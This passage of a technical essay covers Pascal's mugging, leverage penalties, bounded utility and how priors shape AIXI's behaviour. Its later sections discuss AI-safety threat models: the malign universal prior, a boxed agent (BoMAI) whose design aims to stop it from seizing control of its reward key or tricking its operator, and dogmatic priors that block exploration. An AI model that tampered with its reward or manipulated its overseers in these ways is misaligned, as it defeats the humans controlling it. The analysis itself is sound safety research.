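The expected utilities of a computable utility function therefore converge only if the function is bounded, meaning its values stay between two fixed limits. A steeper computable penalty on program length doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help with the self-indication sum.

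De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything they ever perceive. If a program can certify arbitrarily high utilities from finite stretches of perception, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If it can also certify arbitrarily low ones, every policy's expected utility is undefined, so the agent cannot compare policies.

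The second theorem does not cover the mugging directly, because the victims live in simulations that the person being mugged never perceives. De Blanc questions the restriction to perceptions, because it is like caring only about one's perception of one's family. Without this restriction, convergence depends on the particular utility function. A utility function that counts lives still makes the sum diverge, as it did under self-indication, whether or not the agent sees the people.

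De Blanc also suggests using fewer hypotheses, a bounded utility function or an uncomputable one. As an example of an uncomputable utility function, he gives the Kolmogorov complexity of one's perceptions, which he says has a finite expected value. This is true for his illustrative prior, which gives the ith program in a list a weight proportional to 2^-i, but false for a prior with weights of 2^-K. Such a prior gives the strings of length l a total weight of at least some constant divided by l^2, and most of these strings have a complexity of about l. The expected complexity is therefore at least a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

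### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty on influence in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* quotes the comment's opening, where Hanson notes that others had suggested a low prior probability for states in which many people are hurt. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson's own proposal starts from how unlikely anyone is to be in a unique position to affect many others. Yudkowsky calls this the leverage penalty.

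If one person's choice decides the fate of N people, then few people can be in that position. Yudkowsky allows for up to ten people sharing responsibility for an outcome, and for up to ten decisions of similar importance in each person's life. At most about 100 people can then hold such power over the same N, so a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of being one of them. For a world h, the expected number of lives that depend on your choice is at most

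2^-K(h) × (100/N) × N = 100 × 2^-K(h).

N cancels out, and by Kraft's inequality the sum over all worlds is at most 100. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, paying him saves at most 100 × 2^-1000 lives on average, however large N is.

The penalty on program length is still necessary. If the probability of saving N lives were exactly 1/N, every value of N would contribute one expected life, and the sum over all N would be infinite. Yudkowsky imagines someone who exploits this by offering the mugger a penny to save only 3↑↑↑3/500 lives, which is still one expected life for a five-hundredth of the price. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the promised payoff, to limit an agent's losses.

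A leverage penalty applies to your position in the world and leaves the world's weight unchanged, unlike a penalty on the number of people who exist.

| A world with N people | Penalty on existence | Leverage penalty |
|---|---|---|
| You cannot affect any of the others | 1/N | none |
| Everyone decides only about their own life | 1/N | none |
| You alone decide what happens to everyone | 1/N | about 1/N |
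| You belong to a group of M people who decide for everyone | 1/N | about M/N |

An astronomer can therefore accept any number of distant galaxies without a penalty. But the leverage penalty does affect theories about our own future. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies we can reach might one day support 10^80 centuries of life, and that this future depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at around 10^-68.

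That is a penalty of about 226 bits, which ordinary experience can overcome. If only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries belong to people with experiences like ours, looking around a room is enough to identify us as early humans. Being one of the 10,000 people who do most to prevent extinction adds only 23 bits.

### Evidence that cannot convince

Yudkowsky's main objection to the penalty is that it can be too large for any evidence a person could receive in a lifetime to overcome. He calls someone who applies it a "Pascal's Muggle". In his example, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives and then tears open the sky to show the console he would use. The Muggle believes in the hole in the sky but still refuses to pay. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of experience could never favour one hypothesis over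 another by more than 10^(10^26) to 1.

In a second scene, a physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, whose existence depends on humanity surviving now. The Muggle therefore rejects the equations. This seems worse than doubting a magician, because the equations meet every ordinary standard for a good theory.

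Yudkowsky replies that the Muggle may be right to remain unconvinced. If even a tiny fraction of N people hallucinate a hole in the sky, then for a large enough N, they vastly outnumber the one person who really has the power. To believe in your leverage, you must think that your experiences are at least as rare as the leverage itself. This is a good reply if the N people can have such experiences, but it gives no reason for doubt if the story is about N minds that are nothing like yours.

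A Muggle can also act on the evidence without believing the mugger. Yudkowsky supposes that the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The probability of saving N lives then rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, so paying saves a billion lives on average. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence, not on N. Yudkowsky finds this "overly clever" because the Muggle hands over five dollars while almost certain that it does no good. His calculation also omits the penalty on program length. If the story takes 1,000 bits, a factor of a billion offsets only about 30 of them, and the Muggle should still refuse.

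Yudkowsky would react to the hole in the sky by questioning his prior. A reasoner with limited computing power may have been wrong to assign a probability of 1/N, and strong evidence for something supposedly impossible suggests such a mistake. He insists that the mugger must produce the evidence, because imagining it should not change the prior.

This is sensible advice for people, but it does not justify the penalty. Suppose you think there is a 10^-20 chance of seeing the sky open, and you know that if you saw it, you would give the mugger a 1% chance of being honest. Your present probability that he is honest should then be at least 10^-22, which is far too high to offset the stake of 3↑↑↑3 lives. Yudkowsky admits that his position is logically incoherent and attributes this to limited computing power. That cannot excuse incoherence in a universal prior, which describes an ideal reasoner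 without such limits.

Others accept the Muggle's stubbornness. *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising justification for refusing to pay is extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that a penalty on large utilities would still allow some long-shot gambles.

### Deriving the penalty from addresses

The factor 1/N looks like the penalty for specifying one person among N. Yudkowsky describes a multiverse in which each world gets an amount of "magical reality fluid" equal to 2^-K and divides it among its causal elements, the events that influence one another. He chose the silly name to mark his own confusion about the subject. Each of N elements gets 1/N of its world's fluid, which is the equal-address rule applied to events instead of observers. He finds this somewhat plausible because quantum amplitudes also preserve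 a total as they flow between configurations.

*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* similarly suggests combining Solomonoff's prior with self-sampling, but notes that sampling only from people who make decisions gives no penalty to a world with one person and N animals, even though the person may decide the fate of every animal. Sampling from causal elements includes the animals, but the elements cannot all have equal shares if there are infinitely many of them. Yudkowsky suspects that infinity may then be the problem.

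Universal addresses, as in UDASSA, can handle infinite worlds but do not produce the leverage penalty, because the person with the console may have a short address no matter how many other people exist. The probability of being that person then stays above a fixed minimum even as the number of lives at stake grows without limit. *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* also notes that a simplicity prior doesn't contain a leverage penalty, and a commenter on it is unsure how to construct one correctly.

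Even equal addresses work only if you count the effects of a single person's choice. *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior* considers an agent that chooses a policy for all its copies at once.

1. In one world there are N copies of you, and one of them meets an honest mugger who controls N lives. This favours paying.
2. In a much more probable world there are also N copies, but one in 10^10 meets an impostor and loses five dollars. The combined losses favour refusing.
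3. In a third world there are N^2 copies, N of whom meet honest muggers with power over N lives each. This puts N^2 lives at stake and favours paying again.
4. A world with N^2 copies and only impostors reverses the answer once more, and the series continues with N^3.

The result depends on where you stop, as with the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. The leverage penalty limits your chance of being the powerful copy, but not the expected population. A policy that applies to every copy multiplies the effects by the number of copies. This cancels the penalty, just as self-indication cancels the factor 1/N in the equal-address rule.

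The post also considers giving every life a share of a fixed total and counting its welfare in proportion to that share. If your own share is 10^-100, nobody can affect more than 10^100 times your share. To believe the mugger, you would have to believe that your share is at most about 1/N, and you can refuse if you think this has a probability below 10^-100. The expected utilities then converge. But there may be no objective shares, and the post questions why anyone should care more about an experience in one part of the universe than in another. The solution also works only because it limits total utility, so one could adopt a bounded utility function directly.

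### Bounded utility and negligible probabilities

A bounded utility function makes every expected utility finite under any prior. It changes what the agent values but not what it believes, so the agent can still judge the physicist's new equations on their merits. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice, which cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, also support this approach because they imply that utility is bounded.

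For example, let the utility of saving N lives be

U(N) = N / (N + 10^10).

The first ten billion lives have a utility of 1/2, and no number of lives can reach 1. If we could instead spend the five dollars on a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one life, that would have an expected utility of about 10^-13. We should then pay the mugger only if his story has a probability above 10^-13, and a 1,000-bit story has a prior probability far below that. Strong enough evidence can still raise the probability above the threshold.

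However, this function treats large numbers of people strangely. Increasing the number saved from 10^20 to 2 × 10^20 adds only half as much utility as saving the first person. Raising the limit makes this happen at larger numbers but cannot prevent it. If the function counts everyone who exists, the value of saving a life here also depends on how many people live in distant galaxies, which many find hard to accept.

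*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) recommends ignoring tiny probabilities instead, because they may violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory. It acknowledges that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The rule also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. Any exact sequence of 60 coin flips has a probability of about 10^-18, so with a threshold of 10^-15 we would ignore every possible result unless we grouped them. And a threshold of 2^-1000 would still include 900-bit programs that simulate 3↑↑↑3 people, so the sum would be finite but dominated by these programs.

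A more realistic mugging, from *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, tests these remedies without magic or up-arrow notation. A stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future, which any everyday action has a minute chance of changing. If 10^80 centuries of life are at stake and buying the pint improves their chances by 10^-60, the expected gain is 10^20 centuries. The leverage penalty doesn't prevent this, because our experience has already overcome the 226-bit penalty against our being early humans. We could dismiss the stranger by ignoring probabilities below 10^-15, but we could also do so with any utility function with a limit of 1, under which the pint is worth at most 10^-60.

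## What the choice changes for AIXI's prior over environments

AIXI's utility function is bounded by definition, since its rewards and the weighted average of future rewards that it maximises both lie between 0 and 1. No prior can make this average infinite, so AIXI needs no penalty on the number of people an environment contains. A mugger's threat affects AIXI's choices only through AIXI's own rewards. If the mugger's story has a probability of 2^-1000, it can change the expected value of an action by at most 2^-1000.

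AIXI's prior is the mixture ξ, except that each hypothesis now takes the agent's actions as input. If a stands for the actions so far and e for the percepts, then

ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^-K(ν) ν(e | a), summed over all environments ν,

where ν(e | a) is the probability that ν responds to these actions with these percepts. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define the value of a policy from round t onwards as the expected value, under ξ, of

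(γ_t r_t + γ_t+1 r_t+1 + …) / (γ_t + γ_t+1 + …).

Here r_t is the reward in round t, and the discount weights γ_t are fixed numbers with a finite sum, so rewards in the distant future count for little. AIXI follows a policy with the highest value after every history.

### What an environment has to specify

An environment is a rule for one agent's percepts, so it need not describe a world. A program that produces the percepts by simulating a world needs Hutter's universe program and observer program, plus a specification of where the agent's actions enter that world. This specification is usually short, because sensors and motors tend to belong to the same body and the program can give one position relative to the other.

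K(ν) has no term for the size of the world. By Hutter's guesses, specifying our environment takes about 160,000 bits for the laws and 111 for the address.

Different programs can produce the same percepts and so define the same environment. One may simulate every galaxy, while another simulates only what can ever reach the agent's sensors. If the prior penalises each simulated galaxy, the environment can still get its weight in the mixture from the second program. If leaving out the distant galaxies takes 50 bits of extra code, the penalty can reduce the environment's weight by at most about 50 bits.

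### The cost of a fixed charge

Let μ be the true environment. The sum for ξ includes the term for μ, and no term is negative, so

ξ(e | a) ≥ 2^-K(μ) μ(e | a).

This is dominance. Taking natural logarithms gives

ln μ(e | a) − ln ξ(e | a) ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

This applies Sterkenburg's bound on a mixture's extra log loss to the true environment, with the loss measured in nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats.

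If we penalise μ by an extra b bits, its weight falls to 2^-(K(μ)+b) and the limit rises by b ln 2. The 111-bit address therefore adds about 77 nats, compared with about 110,900 for the laws. Suppose a percept is a fair coin flip and the mixture gives heads a probability of 0.6. This error adds about 0.02 nats per round on average, so 77 nats allow about 3,800 such rounds.

For a deterministic sequence of bits, the limit applies to the number of errors. Whenever the mixture predicts the wrong bit, it gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2. After k errors, the mixture's probability for the whole sequence is therefore at most 2^-k, but dominance keeps it at least 2^-K(μ), so there can be at most K(μ) errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, gives the same limit. Adding 111 bits to K(μ) raises the limit by 111 errors.

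A fixed penalty preserves dominance, but it can do little to improve prediction. If a k-bit program can approximate a penalised mixture from below, that mixture is itself one of the hypotheses in ξ, so the total log loss of ξ exceeds that of the mixture by at most k ln 2 nats. If specifying the penalised mixture takes 1,000 bits, the penalty can improve on the standard prior by at most 693 nats in total, even if our world is exactly as small as the penalty would lead us to expect. This bound applies to computable penalties on time and memory, but not to division by N(p), which is not lower semicomputable.

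*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proves that, up to a constant, a predictor can outperform the universal one only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data. The paper gives the machine a second input tape that holds all the information the predictor already has, such as a snapshot of the web, and measures program length relative to that tape. A short command to download the text is then enough to produce *Hamlet*.

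On such a machine, the number of bits needed to specify an agent's address depends on what the agent knows. If the tape records the agent's position in an easily found place, a program needs only a few bits to look it up, and most of the 77 nats disappear. A larger tape does not help by itself. The paper's example is Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book and so has the same problem as the list of all 100-bit strings.

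### Charges that grow with the output

The limit behaves differently when the penalty grows with the output. The table gives the extra loss allowed under each of four penalties on the true environment.

| Charge after n percepts | Bits after a million percepts | Extra loss allowed, in nats | Per percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 bits, fixed | 111 | 77 | 0.00008 |
| log2 n bits | 19.9 | 13.8 | 0.00001 |
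| n/1,000 bits | 1,000 | 693 | 0.0007 |
| n bits | 1,000,000 | 693,000 | 0.69 |

Only a fixed penalty guarantees dominance, meaning that the prior gives every percept sequence at least a constant fraction of the probability the true environment gives it. A penalty of log2 n bits after n percepts loses dominance, but the extra loss per percept still tends to zero, much as it does for speed priors on data that are easy to compute. With a penalty of one bit per percept, the bound on loss is useless for binary percepts, because assigning each value a probability of one half also loses one bit (0.69 nats) per percept.

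The agent's behaviour depends on whether the penalty grows at the same rate in every environment. If the penalty depends only on the number of percepts, it is the same for all environments still running after n rounds, so it doesn't change their relative odds. The probability they lose goes to the possibility that the percepts stop. Leike and Hutter mention that this can be interpreted as the environment ending or the agent dying, and in either case there are no further rewards.

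A penalty of one bit per percept makes AIXI act as if each round had a one-half chance of being the last. If the two rounds have equal discount weights, it would prefer a reward of 0.6 now to a reward of 1 in the next round. A penalty of log2 n bits for n percepts is milder, because after n rounds AIXI acts as if it had a one-half chance of another n rounds. Penalising percepts makes the agent less patient but does not change which kind of environment it expects.

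A penalty that grows faster for the true environment than for its rivals can permanently favour a rival. Suppose the penalty is log2 of the simulated population, and the true environment's population doubles every round. The true environment contains a fair coin, but a rival with a constant population gives heads a probability of 0.6. The true environment loses 0.69 nats per round to the penalty, while the rival loses only 0.02 to its prediction errors, so the rival stays ahead forever. The true environment can overtake it only if some program produces the same percepts without simulating all those people.

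If the population doubles every 1,000 rounds instead, the penalty is about 0.0007 nats per round. The evidence is then enough to rule out any rival hypothesis whose probabilities for the coin are wrong by more than about two percentage points, but smaller errors can persist.

### Why a few bits matter to an agent

The bounds on prediction error cover only the percepts that AIXI receives. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't take.

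For example, suppose AIXI is in a room where staying gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. Two environments with equally long programs fit its history. In one, there is a large world outside, and leaving gives a reward of 1 in every round. In the other, there is nothing outside, and leaving gives 0 forever. If the two are equally likely, staying and leaving both have an expected reward of 0.5 per round. If we penalise the large world by one bit for its size, its probability falls to 1/3, so the expected reward for leaving also falls to 1/3 and AIXI stays. Nothing it sees in the room can change these odds, so the one-bit penalty keeps it there permanently.

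With a larger penalty, AIXI stays in the room even when the reward there is tiny. If we divide the large world's weight by its number of galaxies, 10^11, which is a penalty of about 37 bits, AIXI stays as long as the room's reward is more than about 10^-11 per round.

The choice of reference machine can have the same effect. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call the dogmatic prior:

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "never leave the room", and a small number ε.
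2. Define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Use the mixture ξ' = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It still gives every environment a positive weight, so it is still a universal mixture.
4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to every percept. The odds between them therefore stay at 1 to ε.
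5. A departure from π earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. Following π is the only optimal action as long as its expected value is above ε.

With ε = 0.01, every environment keeps at least 1/200 of its original weight, so the limit on extra loss rises by ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. The 111-bit address raises that limit by 77 nats. The change with ε = 0.01 is still far more harmful to an agent, because it concentrates weight on an environment that penalises exploration.

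In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI with the dogmatic prior follows π and does worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward would avoid this problem, because the punishment it expects for deviating from π comes later.

They also construct an "indifference prior" for agents that live for m rounds. Their machine uses the first m bits of each program as a key to scramble the agent's actions. All keys are equally likely, so the percepts do not depend on what the agent does, and every policy is optimal. Leike's thesis adds a "Gödel prior" under which AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, takes no actions.

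Requiring that a machine and an ordinary one can simulate each other with short programs may not exclude dogmatic machines. A dogmatic machine needs only about log2(1/ε) bits to simulate the ordinary one, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01. The program that simulates the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one has to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε, all of which may be simple. The test also assumes that we already know which machine is ordinary.

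More exploration might also help. Laurent Orseau had already proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds periods of exploration, and in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right goal, because BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and because an agent can meet the standard by entering a trap where no action makes any difference.

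A commenter on *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* argues that a prior you endorse would not favour any environment so strongly that it prevents reasonable exploration. Forcing an agent with a bad prior to explore would not help enough, because exploration might not rule out every bad environment, and those that remain could cause disaster later. Whether a prior allows reasonable exploration is a good test of it, though the test doesn't tell us how to find such a prior. Someone who wants an agent to investigate whether there is a large world outside the room should not give it a prior that divides each hypothesis's weight by the number of galaxies it implies.

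### Scoring agents by their average reward

The same dependence affects a proposed measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that applies to any machine, and developed it from an ordering of agents in which AIXI comes first. An agent is intelligent, on this definition, if it can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, the score of a policy π is

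Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(ν) V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν,

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in environment ν from the first round. The score equals the value of π under the mixture ξ, so AIXI has the highest possible score if we use the same reference machine for the agent and the measure.

If AIXI's prior and the intelligence measure use different universal Turing machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Both results follow from the dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI imitate any computable policy for as many rounds as we like.

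Leike and Hutter also considered Pareto optimality, which does not use weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard, because whenever a rival policy chooses a different action, some computable environment rewards the original action forever and punishes the rival's.

A penalty for size would change the weights in the measure, but penalising our universe alone would hardly matter. An environment with a 160,111-bit program contributes at most 2^-160,111 to any score, so even removing it changes almost nothing. The environments with the shortest programs dominate the score, and a penalty matters if it affects them. For instance, if we divide by N(p) and count percepts as output, every environment that never stops producing percepts drops out of the measure, however short its program.

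AIXI's behaviour differs from its score in this respect. As AIXI receives percepts, environments that predict them badly lose weight, so a very long program that predicts them well can come to dominate its decisions.

### Large worlds that influence predictions

Paul Christiano argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that short programs for large worlds could make a universal prior dangerous to use. Such a program may generate a universe where intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants could work out that agents elsewhere base decisions on a universal prior, and might want to influence those decisions. They could then choose a place in their universe with a short address and write sequences of symbols there.

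One hypothesis in the prior is a program that simulates an inhabited universe and outputs the symbols it reads at a particular place there. If those symbols match an agent's percepts so far, the hypothesis gains weight, and the inhabitants can choose the next symbols to suit their own aims. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, expands on this argument and constructs examples.

The inhabitants must first find our world among all the others, but this need not make their hypothesis much longer than the direct one, because the search takes computation, which the prior does not penalise. They can also ignore sequences on which no important decision depends. Let f be the share of the prior's probability on the sequences that do matter. If the inhabitants write only those, in proportion to their prior probabilities, each becomes 1/f times as probable as before. Running their universe and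 finding the right place takes c bits, which divides the probability by 2^c. Their hypothesis therefore outweighs the direct one if 1/f is greater than 2^c.

Suppose that the shortest laws that allow intelligent life take k bits, and that an important decision-maker in such a universe has an address of d bits. Then f is at least about 2^-(k+d). If the inhabitants' chosen place has an address of s bits, c is k + s. The k bits cancel out, so the inhabitants can win only if s is less than d. With d = 111 and s = 50, their advantage is at most 61 bits, and it shrinks if many decisions are important or if few civilisations would attempt this. The argument therefore depends on whether an address chosen to be easy to find is much shorter than that of a decision-maker who did not choose theirs.

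Penalties for computation or population would reduce the advantage, but not reliably. If producing our percepts through the inhabitants' universe takes a million times as many steps as simulating our universe directly, a penalty of log2 t adds only 20 bits. Dividing by a population of 10^24 would add 80 bits, enough to offset the 61-bit advantage, but our own universe might receive an equally large penalty for its population.

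*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the argument works. The inhabitants live in a computable universe, so they can only approximate the universal prior. If the agent they want to influence also uses an approximation, the programs inside it have less computing power than the agent, so any approximation they contain is coarser. The agent's predictions may then depend on a series of ever coarser approximations, and it is unclear whether that series converges.

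The argument therefore depends on a gap between the power needed to use a prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* replies that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency. That makes a gap plausible, but it doesn't show that the inhabitants could predict a particular agent's prior precisely enough to control it.

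The limits on prediction errors offer some protection. Whenever the inhabitants write a symbol that differs from what happens, their hypothesis loses weight. For deterministic percepts, the mixture can make at most K(μ) errors, or about 160,000 on Hutter's guesses. But this doesn't limit the harm each error does, and a single false prediction could be enough if it leads an agent to do something irreversible.

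### Charging for memory

A penalty can also be useful by stopping an agent from considering certain possibilities. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a danger in AIXI. If AIXI learned that its reward depends on which key somebody presses, and it could take over the world and control the key itself, that plan would bring the highest reward. They therefore design an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that should eventually see no benefit in affecting anything outside one room.

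BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in observations and rewards. It maximises only the rewards of the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and its remaining rewards are zero, so nothing BoMAI causes outside the room can affect the rewards it maximises.

However, BoMAI has to learn this from its percepts, which may not be enough. In one environment, the reward is the number that the operator types. In another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The two environments predict the same percepts if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But in the second, BoMAI might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number. As with the large world outside AIXI's room, only the prior can favour one environment over the other.

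Cohen and colleagues use a prior that penalises the memory a program uses during an episode, but not the memory it uses between episodes. Each program runs on a machine with two work tapes. One has ℓ cells and is always available. The other is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. The weight of an environment is proportional to β^ℓ times a factor that depends on the program, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, each cell adds a penalty of one bit.

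This penalty applies to memory used during an episode, so it does not penalise large worlds as such. A program can update any number of galaxies between episodes without penalty. It needs extra episode memory only if it simulates outside events while the episode is running. A program has to do this if it models an environment where BoMAI's actions affect its current rewards through the outside world, whereas a program that models the true environment can treat the outside as frozen until the door opens.

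The later prior, in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), penalises ℓ + log2 S, where S is the number of internal states in the Turing machine. Without the log2 S term, a machine could avoid some of the penalty by storing information in its states instead of its memory cells. Doubling the number of states is as good as adding one memory cell.

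An environment is benign, roughly, if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions have caused. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The true environment has a positive prior probability. So does the true policy of a human mentor, who sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions.
- Any environment that is not benign but predicts accurately enough uses more episode memory than the true environment.

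Under these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI's most probable environment is benign in every episode after some point tends to 1 as β tends to 0. BoMAI plans with that single environment, so it eventually sees no benefit in affecting the outside world. The proof has three steps:

1. Combine all environments that use more memory than the true one into a single rival. A small enough β makes the true environment's prior weight more than c times the rival's.
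2. To overtake the true environment, the rival must then give the percepts more than c times as much probability. The chance that this happens infinitely often is at most 1/c.
3. BoMAI's most probable environment eventually predicts accurately. By the second assumption, any accurate environment that is not benign belongs to the rival, so with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c, none of them stays in contention.

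The proof can require an extreme penalty on memory. In the 2019 version, let v be the factor for the true environment's program, where all such factors add up to at most 1. If the true environment uses ℓ cells, its weight is v × β^ℓ, while environments with more cells have a combined weight of at most β^ℓ × β/(1 − β). The first weight is at least 1,000 times the second if β/(1 − β) is below v/1,000. If v is 2^-160,000, this means a penalty of about 160,010 bits per memory cell, more than the length of the whole program. Under such a prior, an environment's weight depends first on its memory use, and program length matters mainly between environments that use the same number of cells.

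The penalty on the true environment is finite, so dominance still holds, but learning could take extremely long. If simulating the room takes 10^12 cells, the penalty is about 1.6 × 10^17 bits, and the bound on extra loss rises by about 1.1 × 10^17 nats. The penalty per cell has to be this large because the second assumption guarantees a difference of only one cell. If every environment that is not benign needed at least a billion more cells, about 0.00016 bits per cell would be enough, and the true environment's penalty would be only 1.6 × 10^8 bits.

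The evidence for the second assumption is weak. Cohen and colleagues took tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, and measured the widest layer of the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each task. Networks for larger environments tended to be wider, from 8 units for a task with three state variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But the network for another task with 24 variables was only 400 units wide, and the widths partly reflect what programmers happened to choose. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no data of this kind.

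The human mentor addresses the problem that a prior can prevent exploration. At the start of each episode, BoMAI hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and which tends to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, so a dogmatic prior cannot keep it below the mentor's level forever. However, BoMAI may never learn about actions the mentor does not take.

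All these guarantees concern the long run. For the period before BoMAI's most probable environment becomes benign, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. A mentor can easily demonstrate that opening the door ends BoMAI's rewards, so BoMAI should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.
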